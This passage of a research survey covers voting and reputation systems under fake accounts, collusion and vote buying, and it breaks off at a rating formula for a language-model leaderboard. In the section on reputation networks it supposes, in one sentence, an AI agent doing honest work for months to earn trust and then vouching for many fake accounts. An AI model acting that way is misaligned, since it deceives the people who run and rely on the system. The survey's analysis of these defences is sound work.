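*Unfolding the mystery of false-name-proofness* (Bu, 2013) studies voting rules that choose a result without a lottery. It shows that if voters are never indifferent between two options, such a rule is false-name-proof exactly when it is strategy-proof, anonymous and population monotonic. Anonymous means that the result doesn't depend on which account cast which ballot. Population monotonic means that a new voter never makes an existing voter better off.

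All three conditions follow from what a voter with several names can do. She can submit a single false ballot, so she must not gain from a false ballot. She can vote under a different name, so the result must not depend on voters' names. Any newcomer might be one of her aliases, so a newcomer's vote must never help her. Majority rule fails only the last condition, because a new vote for A helps A's other supporters.

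Strategy-proofness alone is very restrictive. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that use no chance and can elect any of at least three options. If voters may have any preferences, such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter decides. With two or more voters, an anonymous rule can't be a dictatorship, so no anonymous rule of this kind is strategy-proof. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* concludes that the only strongly false-name-proof rules are constant rules, which elect the same option whatever the ballots.

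That is slightly too strong, because the theorem doesn't cover rules that can elect only two of the options. Suppose a committee keeps A unless every member prefers B, and never considers anything else. One ballot against B blocks it, and a hundred aliases can't overcome that ballot, so extra accounts are useless even though ballots matter. But this rule is hardly more responsive than Conitzer's rule for two options, since it differs only in keeping A where Conitzer's rule would flip a coin.

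Weakening the condition doesn't help much. The main results of *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* require only that nobody gain by abstaining or by casting exact copies of their honest ballot, which are the easiest ballots for a program to produce. These two conditions make copies irrelevant, by the same reasoning that led from 99 votes to one. They also force the rule to be anonymous, and an anonymous rule that uses no chance can't be neutral. If one voter prefers A and another prefers B, swapping the options' names produces the same two ballots, so an anonymous rule must elect the same option as before, but a neutral rule must elect the other one.

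Majority rule has that problem too, since it needs a coin or a chairperson to break a tie. The greater loss is that a rule that ignores copies treats a large majority the same as a small one.

### When another vote costs something

All these results assume that extra accounts are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, drop that assumption for a choice between two options. Each voter casts one vote for free. Every further vote costs her a fraction c of what winning is worth to her, because she has to spend money or time on another account. The best rule is then as follows. If A has at least as many votes as B and B has at least one,

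P(a, b) = min{1, 1/2 + c × (a − b)}.

If only one option receives votes, it wins for certain. If B is ahead, the same formula gives B's chance.

Suppose winning is worth $1,000 to each voter and another account costs $10, so c is 1%. Each vote in A's lead then adds one percentage point to A's chance of winning, until a lead of 50 makes victory certain. One more vote is worth at most $10 to a supporter, so she has no reason to buy another account. The table compares that chance under three rules.

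| Votes for A and B | Majority rule | Free accounts: unanimity or a coin | Another vote costs 1% of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99 and 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 60 and 40 | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| 51 and 49 | 100% | 50% | 52% |

No neutral rule can do better than Wagman and Conitzer's without making a second account profitable or driving some voters away. At a tie, each option must have an even chance. If the next vote for A raised A's chance by more than c, the cost of another vote as a share of what winning is worth, an existing supporter would buy it. A lead of t votes can therefore add at most t × c to the even chance, and Wagman and Conitzer's rule adds exactly that much until it reaches certainty. If c is at least one half, even plain majority rule is safe.

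The rule sometimes elects the less popular option, but Wagman and Conitzer prove that the chance of this disappears as the electorate grows. They assume that voters form their preferences independently, each with the same probability of favouring A. The lead that guarantees victory is 1/(2c) votes, whatever the size of the electorate, while a typical lead grows with the number of voters. If each of n voters is equally likely to favour A or B, the typical lead is about √n, and the rule elects the minority's choice with a probability of roughly

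1/(10 × c × √n)

when n is large. At a cost of 1%, this is about 10% for 10,000 voters and 1% for a million. If opinion leans clearly one way, errors become rare much sooner.

Wagman and Conitzer extend the method to three options by assuming that voters care only about their first choice and that every option receives at least one vote. If an additional vote costs 20% of the prize, an option with three votes wins 73% of the time when the other two have one vote each. They found no general formula for four or more options and suggest computing a good rule for each case.

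### When accounts become cheap

Software agents push the cost of an extra vote towards zero. Suppose a vote from another account costs five cents, close to the median fee that *AgentValve* cites for a feedback record on Ethereum, and winning is worth $1,000. Then c is 0.005%, and an option needs a lead of 10,000 votes to be sure of winning. With 5,500 votes against 4,500, it wins only 55% of the time. In an evenly divided electorate, keeping the error rate at 1% would take about 40 billion voters, several times the world's population. But if 55% of the voters favour A, 100,000 voters are enough to guarantee that A wins.

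The organiser also has to set c for the voter with the most at stake. The proof requires that nobody can obtain another vote for less than a fraction c of what winning is worth to her. If one firm has $1 million at stake, a five-cent account costs it 0.000005% of the prize. The organiser must then set c no higher than that, which makes the rule less responsive for everyone. If c is too high, the firm can profitably buy votes.

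Accounts may also get cheaper as their number grows. Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, extended the rule to any pattern of costs. Write C(x) for the total cost of holding x accounts, again as a fraction of the prize. If each further account costs less than the one before, A's chance is

1/2 + C(a) − C(b),

provided that A would not be certain to win with the same number of votes against a single vote for B.

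Software can make costs fall in this way, because its operator pays mainly for the script that registers accounts. Suppose winning is worth $1,000 and a $100 script can open any number of accounts at no further cost. Two accounts then cost as much as a million, so C(a) and C(b) cancel out whenever both options have at least two votes. If A has a million votes and B has two, the result is a coin toss. If B has only one, A still has only a 60% chance of winning. A fee for each account therefore protects the vote better than a one-time hurdle that a program can learn to pass.

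Supporters can also weaken the rule by sharing the cost of extra votes. In Wagman and Conitzer's 2008 example, options A and B have two votes each, and another vote costs 15% of the prize. If A's two supporters agree to cast one more vote each, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each of them gains 30% of the prize after paying 15%. To prevent this, the designer has to make each vote count for less as the number of people who benefit from it grows. If another vote costs 10% of the prize, an option with twice as many votes as its rival then wins only about 57% of the time, even in a very large electorate.

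### Budgets and shortlists

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order, but some decisions don't call for every possible ranking. When members of a club vote on its budget, each member has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Choosing the median of the ideal amounts is then strategy-proof. If five members want $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, the median is $30,000. The member who wants $50,000 can't raise the median by asking for $90,000, because her ballot is already above it.

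She can raise it with extra accounts, though. If she adds four more ballots for $50,000, five of the nine ballots ask for that amount and it becomes the median. The designer can prevent this by adding ballots for a fixed default amount, one fewer than there are real ballots. With a default of $25,000, the club counts five real ballots and four for $25,000, and the median is $25,000. If she adds four ballots, the designer adds four more for the default, and the result stays the same.

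In general, such a rule keeps the default unless all voters want to move away from it in the same direction. It then moves to the ideal amount closest to the default. If the default is $25,000 and the least anyone wants is $30,000, the budget becomes $30,000. But one voter can block a change that everyone else wants. If a thousand members want $50,000 and one wants $20,000, the budget stays at $25,000. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* cites a proof that these are the only strongly false-name-proof rules for single-peaked preferences that are both anonymous and efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

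Voters can also decide several issues at once, such as which items to put on an agenda. A voter's preferences are separable if adding an item she likes on its own improves any list, and adding one she dislikes makes any list worse. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* builds on a 2024 result for this case. If a rule is strategy-proof, extra copies of a ballot never help, and every possible list can win, then each item must require either one vote or everyone's vote to be included. The designer can choose between these two requirements separately for each item.

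Extra accounts have no effect when an item needs only one vote or needs everyone's. If one vote is enough, a supporter doesn't need a second, and opponents can't remove the item with any number of accounts. If the vote must be unanimous, one opponent can block the item, and supporters can't outvote her. A forum might let any member put a question on the agenda but delete an old thread only if everybody agrees. For other decisions, such rules give each account too much power. If any member can add any item, for example, a spammer can fill the agenda from one account.

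Separability is essential. Suppose a hiring committee is considering two professors, X and Y, who can't work together. One member would like to hire either of them, preferably X, but would rather hire nobody than both. Another member votes for Y. If one vote is enough to hire a candidate, the first member's vote for X gets both hired, which is the outcome she likes least. She would do better not to vote, because then the committee would hire only Y.

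*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* proves that no voting rule can meet five conditions at once if voters may have any preferences over lists. Voters must not gain by adding copies of themselves or by abstaining, every list must be able to win, the rule must treat all items equally, and the result must depend only on each voter's favourite list. The conflict appears with just two voters who want different lists of equal length. Equal treatment prevents the rule from choosing either favourite. If it chooses a third list, one of the voters may like that list least and would rather have abstained. Adding even one non-separable ranking to all the separable ones makes the five conditions incompatible.

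### A head start for the status quo

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) ask how large a majority a proposal needs so that fake accounts can't impose it on genuine voters, rather than trying to make extra accounts useless. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) summarises their two aims. Sybil safety means that fake accounts can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and Sybil liveness means that genuine voters can change it even if the fake accounts oppose the change.

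Let σ be the share of fake accounts among all voters, and suppose that a proposal needs more than 1/2 + τ of the votes to pass. According to *Safe Voting*, the rule is safe if everybody votes and σ is at most 2τ. With 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are fake, σ is 10%, so the rule is safe if a proposal needs more than 55% of the votes. Even if all the fake accounts support a proposal, it still needs more than 450 votes from the 900 genuine voters, which is a majority of them. An organiser can get the same result by adding 2τ status quo votes for each voter, or 100 in this example, and applying ordinary majority rule.

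The fake accounts can also vote against a proposal that genuine voters want. The table shows the smallest safe majority for several shares of fake accounts, and the support a proposal needs among genuine voters to reach that majority if all the fake accounts oppose it.

| Share of fake accounts | Required share of all votes | Required share of genuine votes if all fakes oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | more than 50% | more than 50% |
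| 10% | more than 55% | more than 61% |
| 20% | more than 60% | more than 75% |
| 30% | more than 65% | more than 93% |

At one third, the limit reported in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, genuine voters can't pass anything even if they all agree. The rule suits decisions where wrongly keeping the status quo does less harm than wrongly changing it, such as constitutional amendments. It offers little protection if the status quo is the problem, because an attacker who wants to preserve it only needs to block change.

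If half of the 900 genuine voters abstain while all 100 fake accounts vote, the fake accounts' share of the ballots rises from 10% to 18%. The rule is also not false-name-proof, since a supporter whose proposal is one vote short can still gain by adding another account. It can limit the damage, but only if the organiser has a reliable upper bound on the share of fake accounts. That bound is hard to defend without identity checks or fees. Against 900 genuine voters, an attacker needs 450 accounts to make up one third of the total, which would cost $22.50 at five cents each.

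## What limits manipulation by a coalition of genuine voters?

Even if every voter is real and votes only once, a small coalition can decide a close election. Changing how votes are counted does little to prevent this, but a secret ballot makes it much harder to buy the votes a coalition needs.

### How large a coalition has to be

Suppose 10,000 people vote independently, each equally likely to choose A or B. A's lead over B then averages zero, with a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100 votes. About 95% of the time, neither option leads by more than 200 votes, so a bloc of 200 more voters can choose the winner, although it makes up only 2% of the electorate. A bloc of 100 can do so 68% of the time and a bloc of 10 about 8% of the time.

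In a vote between two options, a coalition of genuine voters is a problem only if something outside the ballot holds it together, such as money or a favour in another vote. With three or more options, members can also gain by misreporting their preferences together. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) concludes that collusion in voting appears impossible to avoid, and compares it to forming a political party.

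The square root of the number of voters matters under most other rules too. In *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) studied rules that give each candidate points according to where each voter ranks her. If a coalition grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters, its chance of being able to change the result tends to zero. If it grows faster, and at least two candidates share the highest expected score, it can almost always choose which of them wins. In *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, Xia and Conitzer (2008) extended these results to a class of rules that includes every commonly studied rule they knew of.

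*A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) showed that a coalition's chance of manipulating an election rises smoothly when its size is around the square root of the number of voters. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, found that below that size, each new member adds roughly the same amount to the chance. Making the last-placed candidate win is harder. Under many scoring rules with three candidates, the chance that a coalition can do this grows with the square of its size, so doubling a small coalition roughly quadruples the chance.

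The figures change considerably if the other voters lean towards B. The table shows how many extra votes A then needs to win about 98% of the time.

| Chance that each other voter favours B | Extra votes needed among 10,000 others | Extra votes needed among 1,000,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 51% | 400 | 22,000 |
| 55% | 1,200 | 102,000 |

If voters lean even slightly toward one candidate, a coalition has to grow almost in proportion to the electorate to stop her from winning. Procaccia and Rosenschein prove that if one candidate has the highest expected score, a coalition whose share of the voters shrinks toward zero as the electorate grows can almost never defeat her.

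They also assume that voters decide independently, but real voters follow the same news. If events before the election leave A's support equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%, the bloc of 200 can choose the winner only about 20% of the time. Among a million voters, a bloc of 2,000 can do so only 2% of the time, instead of 95%. The square-root threshold therefore applies when the electorate is almost certain to be evenly divided, which is the situation that best suits a small coalition.

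Low turnout also helps coalitions. In decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), members vote online on proposals, usually with one vote per token they own, and software carries out the result. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) report in *DAO-AI* that turnout is frequently well below 10%. If 1,000 of 10,000 members cast one vote each and opinion is evenly divided, a bloc of about 63 can choose the winner 95% of the time.

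An organiser can limit every bloc's influence to its share of the votes by drawing one ballot at random and letting it decide. The bloc of 200 then raises A's chance only from 50% to 51%. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh note that with three or more options, this is the only strategy-proof method that never elects an option every voter ranks below the same alternative. But few electorates would accept it, because an option that 99% of voters oppose would win one time in a hundred.

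### Can complexity protect an election?

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, nearly every voting rule for three or more options sometimes rewards a false ballot. In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested limiting such manipulation by choosing a rule under which voters can't work out which false ballot to cast.

Conitzer and Walsh describe a problem in which a voter knows everyone else's ballot and wants to know whether any ballot of her own would make her candidate win. Bartholdi and his co-authors found a quick method that works for many voting rules. The voter ranks her candidate first, then fills each further place with any rival who can be ranked there without overtaking him. If at some point no remaining rival can be, no ballot will make her candidate win. But they also found a rule for which the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case without the computing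 time growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger. Bartholdi and Orlin soon proved the same for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to the next remaining candidate on each.

For a single voter, the difficulty of finding a ballot that manipulates the result depends on the number of candidates. With five candidates, there are only 120 possible rankings, and a laptop can try them all. With twenty, there are more than two quintillion, but few elections have that many candidates.

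Coalitions can face a hard problem even with three candidates if votes have different weights, as they do among shareholders or token holders. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) studied such cases in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*. Under the veto rule, each voter names the candidate she opposes, and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Suppose a coalition supports C, who has 12 more vetoes than either A or B and wins ties. If the members' votes weigh 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, they have to place exactly 12 on each rival. The first two members can veto A, and the other four can veto B. With hundreds of members and very large weights, no known method is guaranteed to find such a split quickly.

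However, a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most elections. In *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) give a method that works for almost any rule. The coalition starts with arbitrary ballots and calculates who would win. For each other candidate in turn, all members then rank that candidate first and the original winner last, and check whether the result changes. With ten candidates, they count the votes at most ten times.

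The method always succeeds if the coalition can make either of exactly two candidates win and if moving a candidate from last to first place on a ballot doesn't hurt her. Both conditions are usually met in large elections, since three candidates are rarely close enough for a small coalition to choose among them all. A rule that meets these conditions in most manipulable elections therefore can't be hard to manipulate in most of them. Conitzer and Sandholm remark that a designer could make manipulation hard every time by counting only ballots that contain the solution to a difficult factoring problem, but such a rule would not be satisfactory.

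AI agents weaken this defence further because they can write and run a search program in minutes, which few voters in 1989 could have done, although they can't make an NP-hard problem easy. They are limited more by information than by computation, since all these methods require knowing the other ballots. Hiding the running totals until voting closes therefore probably does more to prevent manipulation than adopting a complicated voting rule.

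### Votes with a rising price

Quadratic voting lets people show how strongly they feel. A voter who casts v votes on an issue spends v² credits, so her first vote costs 1 credit, her second 3 and her tenth 19. She buys votes until the next one would cost more than it is worth to her, so someone who cares twice as much buys about twice as many.

The rising price also makes it cheaper to spread votes across several people. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but ten people can cast one vote each for a total of 10. One person with ten accounts would save just as much. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) calls collusion the system's most concerning disadvantage and shows that a coalition pays least if all its members cast the same number of votes. The paper counts collusion as strictly beneficial only if some member gains and nobody loses. In the example, the nine helpers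 lose one credit each unless the person they help repays them, and she still saves 90 credits if she does.

Coalition members who want different things can trade votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two voters who each care about a different project. With 100 credits, either can cast 10 votes for her own project. If both spend 50 credits on each project, each project receives about 7.1 votes from each voter, or 14.1 in total. If ten voters traded this way, each voter's project would receive about 32 votes instead of 10.

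Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) apply the same idea to donations in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and a common fund pays the part that the donations don't cover. If one person gives $10, the project gets $10, but if ten people give $1 each, it gets $100.

Two donors can exploit the fund by supporting each other's projects. If each has $100 and gives half to either project, both projects receive $200. If one donor breaks the agreement and gives everything to her own project, it receives about $291, while her partner's gets only $50. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) calculates that the agreement holds if the donors meet repeatedly, each stops helping once the other cheats, and they value a dollar in the next round at 48 cents or more. Two sellers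 of identical goods can sustain a monopoly price under almost the same condition. If the fund pays out every month, almost all donors would be patient enough to keep the agreement.

### Discounting people who usually agree

In 2019, Buterin proposed a defence that works on pairs of donors. The fund's contribution to a project is a sum over all pairs of its donors. If two people give $10 each, their pair adds $20. Buterin's rule multiplies each pair's contribution by

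M/(M + S).

Here M is an amount the organiser sets. To find S, she multiplies the two people's donations to each project, takes the square root of each product, and adds the results over all projects. The more two people support the same projects, the less the fund adds on their behalf. The fund never pays more than 2 × M for the pair, however much they give.

Suppose that M is $10 and twenty people each give $10 to the same four projects. They form 190 pairs, and S is $40 for each pair, so the rule reduces the match for each pair to one fifth. The fund pays $760 per project instead of the $3,800 it would pay without the reduction. If four separate groups of twenty had each supported one of the projects, S would be $10 for each pair, and the fund would pay $1,900 per project.

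The twenty people could be a ring that sends money to four sham projects, or neighbours who want a school, a library, a clinic and a park. The rule treats both groups alike because it depends only on who gives to what. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl acknowledge a tension between building communities and deterring collusion.

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2022), in *Beyond Collusion Resistance*, defend such discounts for a different reason. They want to use information about social ties, such as membership of the same groups, to give more weight to agreement between people who have little in common. This aim is reasonable for a fund that serves a whole country or a large online community, but it suits a fund for local projects less well, since the people who benefit from a clinic are bound to be neighbours.

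A discount based on past behaviour also does little against a coalition acting together for the first time. A large coalition can still collect a lot in total, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the membership. With the same M, the limit is $3,800 for twenty people and $398,000 for 200.

### Making votes impossible to sell

A single vote in a large election is cheap to buy because it rarely changes the result. Suppose that B's victory over A is worth $100 to a voter, and that 10,000 others each vote independently and are equally likely to choose A or B. The others tie only about 0.8% of the time, so her vote is worth at most about 80 cents to her, and she should be willing to sell it for $1.

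If 200 supporters of B reason this way, the buyer spends $200 and A's chance of winning rises from about 2% to 98%. Each seller receives $1 and loses about $95 in expectation, nearly all of it because the other 199 also sold, so no voter could have prevented this by refusing to sell.

The deal fails under a secret ballot because the buyer can't check how anyone voted. A voter can take his dollar and still vote for B. The buyer could instead promise to pay her if A wins, since he can verify the result. But the promise would change her vote only if it exceeded the $100 that B's victory is worth to her, so 200 votes would cost him more than $20,000.

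The voter must also be unable to prove how she voted, even if she wants to. Cryptographers call this property receipt-freeness. A voting booth provides it as long as nobody takes photographs inside, but online voting often doesn't. If a DAO records every vote publicly, a vote buyer can write a program that pays the voter as soon as the vote they want appears.

Buterin proposed MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure) in 2019 to bring the secrecy of the voting booth online. Each voter registers a public key and signs her messages with the matching private key. She encrypts each message so that only a coordinator can read it, then posts it on a blockchain. A message can cast a vote or replace her key, which cancels the old one.

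Suppose a vote buyer watches a voter sign a vote for A. She may have replaced her key an hour earlier, in which case the vote won't count. The buyer can't tell, because he can't read her earlier messages. After voting closes, the coordinator decrypts all messages, discards the invalid ones, and publishes the totals with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the count is correct without revealing any ballot.

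MACI's coordinator can't change the result or leave out a vote without invalidating the proof. But he can read every ballot, so voters have to trust him not to tell buyers who voted as agreed. MACI can't help if a voter sells her account before registering a key and the buyer registers his own, and it doesn't stop friends who trust one another from trading votes.

Secrecy also makes pairwise discounts harder to apply, because calculating them requires knowing who supports what, and under MACI only the coordinator knows that.

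*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to prove that an AI agent has acted correctly, including special hardware that certifies which program it runs. A principal who delegates her vote would like proof of how her agent voted, but she could also show that proof to someone who has paid for her vote. To keep votes secret, an organiser may have to forbid such proofs for individual ballots, and principals would then have to trust their agents.

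### Agents that vote alike without agreeing

Agents that run on one model can form a bloc without bribes or messages, since copies of a model often make the same choice. Suppose 1,000 members of an organisation delegate their votes to such agents, and 200 of them leave no instructions on a proposal. If the agents for those 200 all vote in favour, they form a bloc large enough to choose the winner 95% of the time among 10,000 evenly divided voters. Nobody has colluded, so a secret ballot or a penalty for vote buying would not prevent this.

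Research on AI agents as voters consists largely of proposals and simulations. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes an organisation in which agents built from stakeholder profiles score each initiative, and their combined score becomes the final decision without human review. Capponi and colleagues mention communities experimenting with AI delegates, including the DAO Arbitrum, where members have discussed personalised voting agents.

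Capponi and colleagues also tested how an agent running on GPT-4o-mini would have voted on 3,383 past proposals in eight DAOs. The agent read each proposal, the forum discussion and the state of the vote, and had to choose the option that would maximise the organisation's long-term growth. Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with an average of 76.6% for members who had voted at least five times.

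The agent scored high largely because many cases were easy, with the winning option receiving 94% of the voting power on average. On the 156 proposals where the winning option received 60% or less, the agent matched the result only 54% of the time. Hiding the discussion and the running vote changed the agent's choice on only about 4% of proposals, but the model's training data may have included information about some of these decisions.

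The agent is therefore least representative in close votes, where a bloc matters most. Its instructions also mention only the organisation's growth, not what any particular member wants. If a lender and a borrower both used it, it would presumably cast the same vote for both, even on a proposal that helps one at the other's expense.

A voting rule that uses only ballots can't distinguish voters who share a model from voters who share an opinion. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of copying, because two independent voters who each match the result of a two-way vote 92% of the time will agree with each other at least 85% of the time. An organiser who wants to detect copies should look at close votes, where independent voters would disagree more often.

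If agents disclosed their models, the organiser could count all agents running on the same model as one vote. Whether she should depends on what the vote is for. If it is meant to find the right answer to a factual question, it makes sense to count models rather than agents, or to ask several different models, because copies add little. The majority of three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time, but a thousand copies that always make the same mistakes are still right only 80% of the time.

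If the vote is meant to settle what members want, it would be unfair to discount votes from agents that use the same model. A thousand people who want the same thing deserve a thousand votes, even if they all use the same assistant. The discount would also encourage members to hide which model they use. A better rule would require an agent to abstain unless its principal has given it instructions on the matter. The organiser couldn't enforce this from the ballots alone, but she could ask members to confirm their instructions before each important vote. Many would not bother, and the lower turnout would make it easier for a small coalition to win.

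## Can rankings and reputation scores withstand copied accounts?

A reputation score can withstand copied accounts only if the operator trusts certain accounts from the start. A manipulator can also copy what the accounts rate, such as products or AI models, or have many agents repeat one observation until weak evidence looks strong. These kinds of copying need different remedies, and none is complete.

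### Copying the whole network

Many reputation systems compute a score for every account from a network in which each account states how much it trusts others. Google's PageRank, for example, gives a web page a high rank if other highly ranked pages link to it. PageRank is symmetric by Traupman's definition, which means that the scores stay the same if the accounts swap labels. An account's score therefore depends only on its position in the network.

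*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. Suppose a marketplace ranks 1,000 sellers, and the seller in 800th place opens 1,000 new accounts that trust one another in exactly the same pattern as the real sellers. The network now has two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give the copy of the top seller the same score as the original. The attacker therefore owns an account that shares first place, although no genuine user trusts any of the copies.

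Few attackers would copy an entire marketplace, but they may not need to. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) reports a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function can protect its ranking even from an attacker who can add only one account.

### Starting from someone trusted

Some asymmetric functions resist Sybils. These functions measure trust from a chosen starting point, such as the operator's own account. One of them, maximum flow, treats each statement of trust as a pipe with limited capacity and calculates how much water could flow from the operator to a given account.

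PathRank, another asymmetric function, ranks accounts by their shortest path from the operator, with shorter paths ranking better. In the example below, M is the attacker, the numbers in brackets are amounts of trust, and the length of each step is one divided by its amount of trust.

| Account | Trusted by | Maximum flow | PathRank distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | operator (7) | 7 | 0.14 |
| C | A (6) | 6 | 0.31 |
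| B | operator (5) | 5 | 0.20 |
| D | A (1), M (3) | 4 | 0.87 |
| M | B (3) | 3 | 0.53 |

If M opens a thousand accounts, all water to them has to pass through the pipe from B to M, so none of them can score more than 3. A copy of the whole network scores zero because no pipe leads to it.

M can still overtake D by withdrawing her trust, which lowers D's score from 4 to 1. Loiseau notes that maximum flow protects scores but not ranks, while PathRank protects both. Any account that PathRank places above M is closer to the operator than M is, so its shortest path can't run through M and she can't lengthen it. The drawback is that PathRank ignores every recommendation outside the shortest path, so a seller with one strong recommendation gains nothing from a hundred weaker ones.

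Maximum flow has another weakness if the operator calculates each score separately, because M's thousand accounts can each have a score of 3. This matters if the score entitles an account to a loan or a share of computing time. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members work for one another. Advogato uses a flow from a trusted starting account to limit how many false accounts it can accept, as described in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026).

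Somebody has to choose the accounts from which trust spreads. Prost describes EigenTrust, which relies on a set of peers that the designers trust in advance, and SybilRank, which spreads trust from accounts known to be honest. SybilRank also assumes that few genuine users are connected to fake ones. If that holds, an attacker has to win the trust of genuine users, which is harder than opening accounts. But an AI agent that does honest work for a few months could earn enough trust to vouch for many fake accounts.

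A ranking's operator can make a fleet of copied accounts less useful by scoring each account on several signals and counting only the lowest score. An account that scores 9 for popularity, 8 for activity and 2 for recommendations from unrelated users gets a 2 overall, and more fake popularity doesn't raise it. In Prost's simulations, this method made networks of fake accounts lose rank once they manipulated more than a little. It also made the ranking of honest accounts match their quality less closely.

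*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) applies trusted starting accounts to AI agents that decide what to include in a shared knowledge base. Agents with better records have more weight in votes, and newcomers can't review entries at all. In simulations with 100 agents, 82.6% of the entries accepted under this protocol deserved acceptance, compared with 79.1% under majority vote. When more agents behaved badly, the figures were 80.7% for the protocol and 74.0% for majority vote. Reputation weights added 3.2 and 6.9 percentage points to the protocol's figures in the two settings, but keeping votes secret until everyone had voted added more than 8.

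The simulated agents followed simple behavioural types and were not language models, so these results show little about how real agents would behave. The protocol raises an agent's reputation when the agent votes with the winning side, so a bloc large enough to decide votes would gain influence with each one.

### What honest newcomers pay

Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, call it whitewashing when someone escapes a bad reputation by returning under a new name. A system can defend against this by distrusting newcomers, but most of them may be honest.

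Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculate the loss this distrust causes. In their model, players meet in random pairs and can cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 and the victim loses 1, while two players who cheat each other earn nothing. Everybody can see each account's history. In every round, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives.

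If names are permanent, everyone cooperates because players can punish a cheat in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can avoid the punishment by returning as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick's solution is to impose dues on newcomers, who cooperate with established players even though those players cheat them with probability q.

The probability q must be high enough that nobody wants to become a newcomer again. Cheating a cooperator brings an extra 1. Returning as a newcomer costs 2 whenever an established player cheats her, which happens with probability q × (1 − α). She also gives up the extra 1 that she could have earned by cheating newcomers herself, a chance that comes up with probability q × α. Since she stays in the game with probability 1 − α, the dues deter cheating if

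(1 − α) × (2 − α) × q ≥ 1.

If 10% of players leave in each round, established players must cheat newcomers in about 58% of the meetings between them. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 and the established player gains only 1, so the community loses 1. If a share α of players leaves each round, the total loss is α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would produce, which is about 5% when α is 10% and 18% when α is 30%. Losses would be at the high end in markets where AI agents open and close accounts quickly.

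Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does significantly better in a large community whose members occasionally make mistakes. Players could spare newcomers by threatening to stop cooperating altogether after any act of cheating, but a single mistake or malicious player would then end cooperation throughout the community.

Real communities impose milder dues on newcomers. Friedman and Resnick mention that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the person without an established reputation had to send her card first.

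An entry fee also makes a new name expensive, but it is hard to set when players differ in wealth. If 10% of players leave each round, a player stays for ten rounds on average and can expect to earn about 10. A fee of about 1.1 would deter her from cheating and starting again under a new name. Deterring a rich player, to whom money matters a hundredth as much, would take a fee of about 111, far more than the first player could expect to earn. Friedman and Resnick therefore also propose free identifiers limited to one per person, which would require an identity check.

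### Copying the candidates

Even if every rater is genuine, someone can change a ranking by entering the same item twice. In *Independence of clones as a criterion for voting rules*, Tideman (1987) calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the group wins or, if none of them does, which other candidate wins.

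Ordinary elections, in which each voter names one candidate, fail this test. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B. If a near-copy of A enters, A may get 31 votes and the copy 29, so B wins with 40. The single transferable vote avoids this problem because the copy's 29 votes pass to A, who wins by 60 to 40.

Copies can also help a candidate. Suppose 60 voters prefer B and 40 prefer A, and each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below her. B wins 60 to 40. A's supporters now enter a copy of A that every voter ranks just below her. A gets two points from each of her 40 supporters and one from each of the other 60 voters, for a total of 140. B gets two points from each of her 60 supporters, for 120, and loses.

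### Leaderboards for language models

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, has faced both copied raters and copied candidates. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with a formula in which only the difference between two models' ratings matters. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is

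1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

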